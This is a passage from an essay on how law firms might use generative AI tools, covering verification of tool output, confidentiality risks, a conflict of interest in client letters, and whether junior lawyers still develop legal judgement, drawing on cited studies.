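| Advising the client | Draft a letter in plain language | The lawyer's own conclusions, and whether the letter states the risks | The lawyer gives the advice, and the client decides what to do |

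In the first three rows, a lawyer can compare the output with a published source. A tool should save the most time in finding candidates, because the lawyer discards most of them and only has to look up a bad suggestion to reject it. For the late paper, the tool could find the phrase "excusable neglect", *Pioneer* and the main Ninth Circuit cases within minutes. The lawyer would then read those cases and list the later Ninth Circuit decisions that cite *Ahanchian*, in case the tool missed one.

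The check for later treatment is still needed when a tool gives a confident answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports that leading models made highly confident errors on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to India's Specific Relief Act. The published source for this check is a commercial citator, which a lawyer without a subscription may have to use at a law library.

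The last four rows depend on the client's file, on other people or on preferences. Giving a tool the facts it needs can also breach confidentiality. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two protected by a court order. A firm therefore needs to decide which tools may receive client documents before anyone uses one to apply the law to the facts. A tool approved on security grounds may still not be good enough for the task. Williams notes that New York's court system makes this distinction for its own staff and tells them that general-purpose AI tools are not suitable for legal research.

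The lawyer has to tell the client about the late paper but has a personal interest in making the missed deadline sound minor. A tool asked for a reassuring letter will probably write one, and checking it against sources would not reveal the conflict of interest. A colleague who had no part in the mistake should read the letter before it goes out and help decide whether the client needs independent advice.

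### Do juniors still learn to judge?

In every row of the table, a lawyer makes the final decision and must know enough to make it. Lawyers have usually gained that knowledge partly by doing research as juniors and having a senior lawyer correct it. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* warns that people who habitually delegate routine tasks lose core skills such as legal reasoning. If so, firms could eventually run short of people able to supervise the tools.

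The available experiments don't show such a loss over short periods. In the 2026 Minnesota trial, students who used Gemini to learn an area of law later wrote better memos without it. Daniel Schwarcz told Law360 that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer", but the trial can't support a claim that broad. As Midwest Frontier AI points out, the trial compared students who used AI from the start with students who used it only as a final editor. It also lasted only hours, and nobody practised finding cases.

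An experiment outside law found something similar. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the gain was still there a week later. It came partly from spending less time writing and more time looking for information. Juniors might benefit in the same way if they spent the time saved reading more cases, but not if the firm gave them the next assignment instead.

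Nobody appears to have followed junior lawyers long enough to see whether they develop what Llewellyn called situation sense. Much of it probably comes from work that looks wasteful, such as reading ten cases that turn out not to help and learning why. A junior who receives three good cases from a tool misses that practice. But a junior who spends a day on keyword searches may learn little beyond how to search.

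The Minnesota results suggest a reasonable compromise for now. A junior could use a tool to learn the rule, read the main cases in full, and then write how the rule applies to the client's facts without the tool, as the students did in their second memo. For the late paper, the junior would decide alone whether the calendar mistake is more like the one in *Ahanchian* or the jet lag, and defend the choice to a senior lawyer.

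Thomson Reuters argues that spotting AI errors is a separate skill that lawyers must learn, through checklists and simulated cases. The company sells legal AI, but its argument is plausible, because doing research doesn't by itself teach anyone to doubt a well-written paragraph. A firm could put known errors into practice briefs, including a reversed holding and a missing controlling case, and record which ones its lawyers miss. Publishing the results would start to supply the measurements that Williams found lacking.
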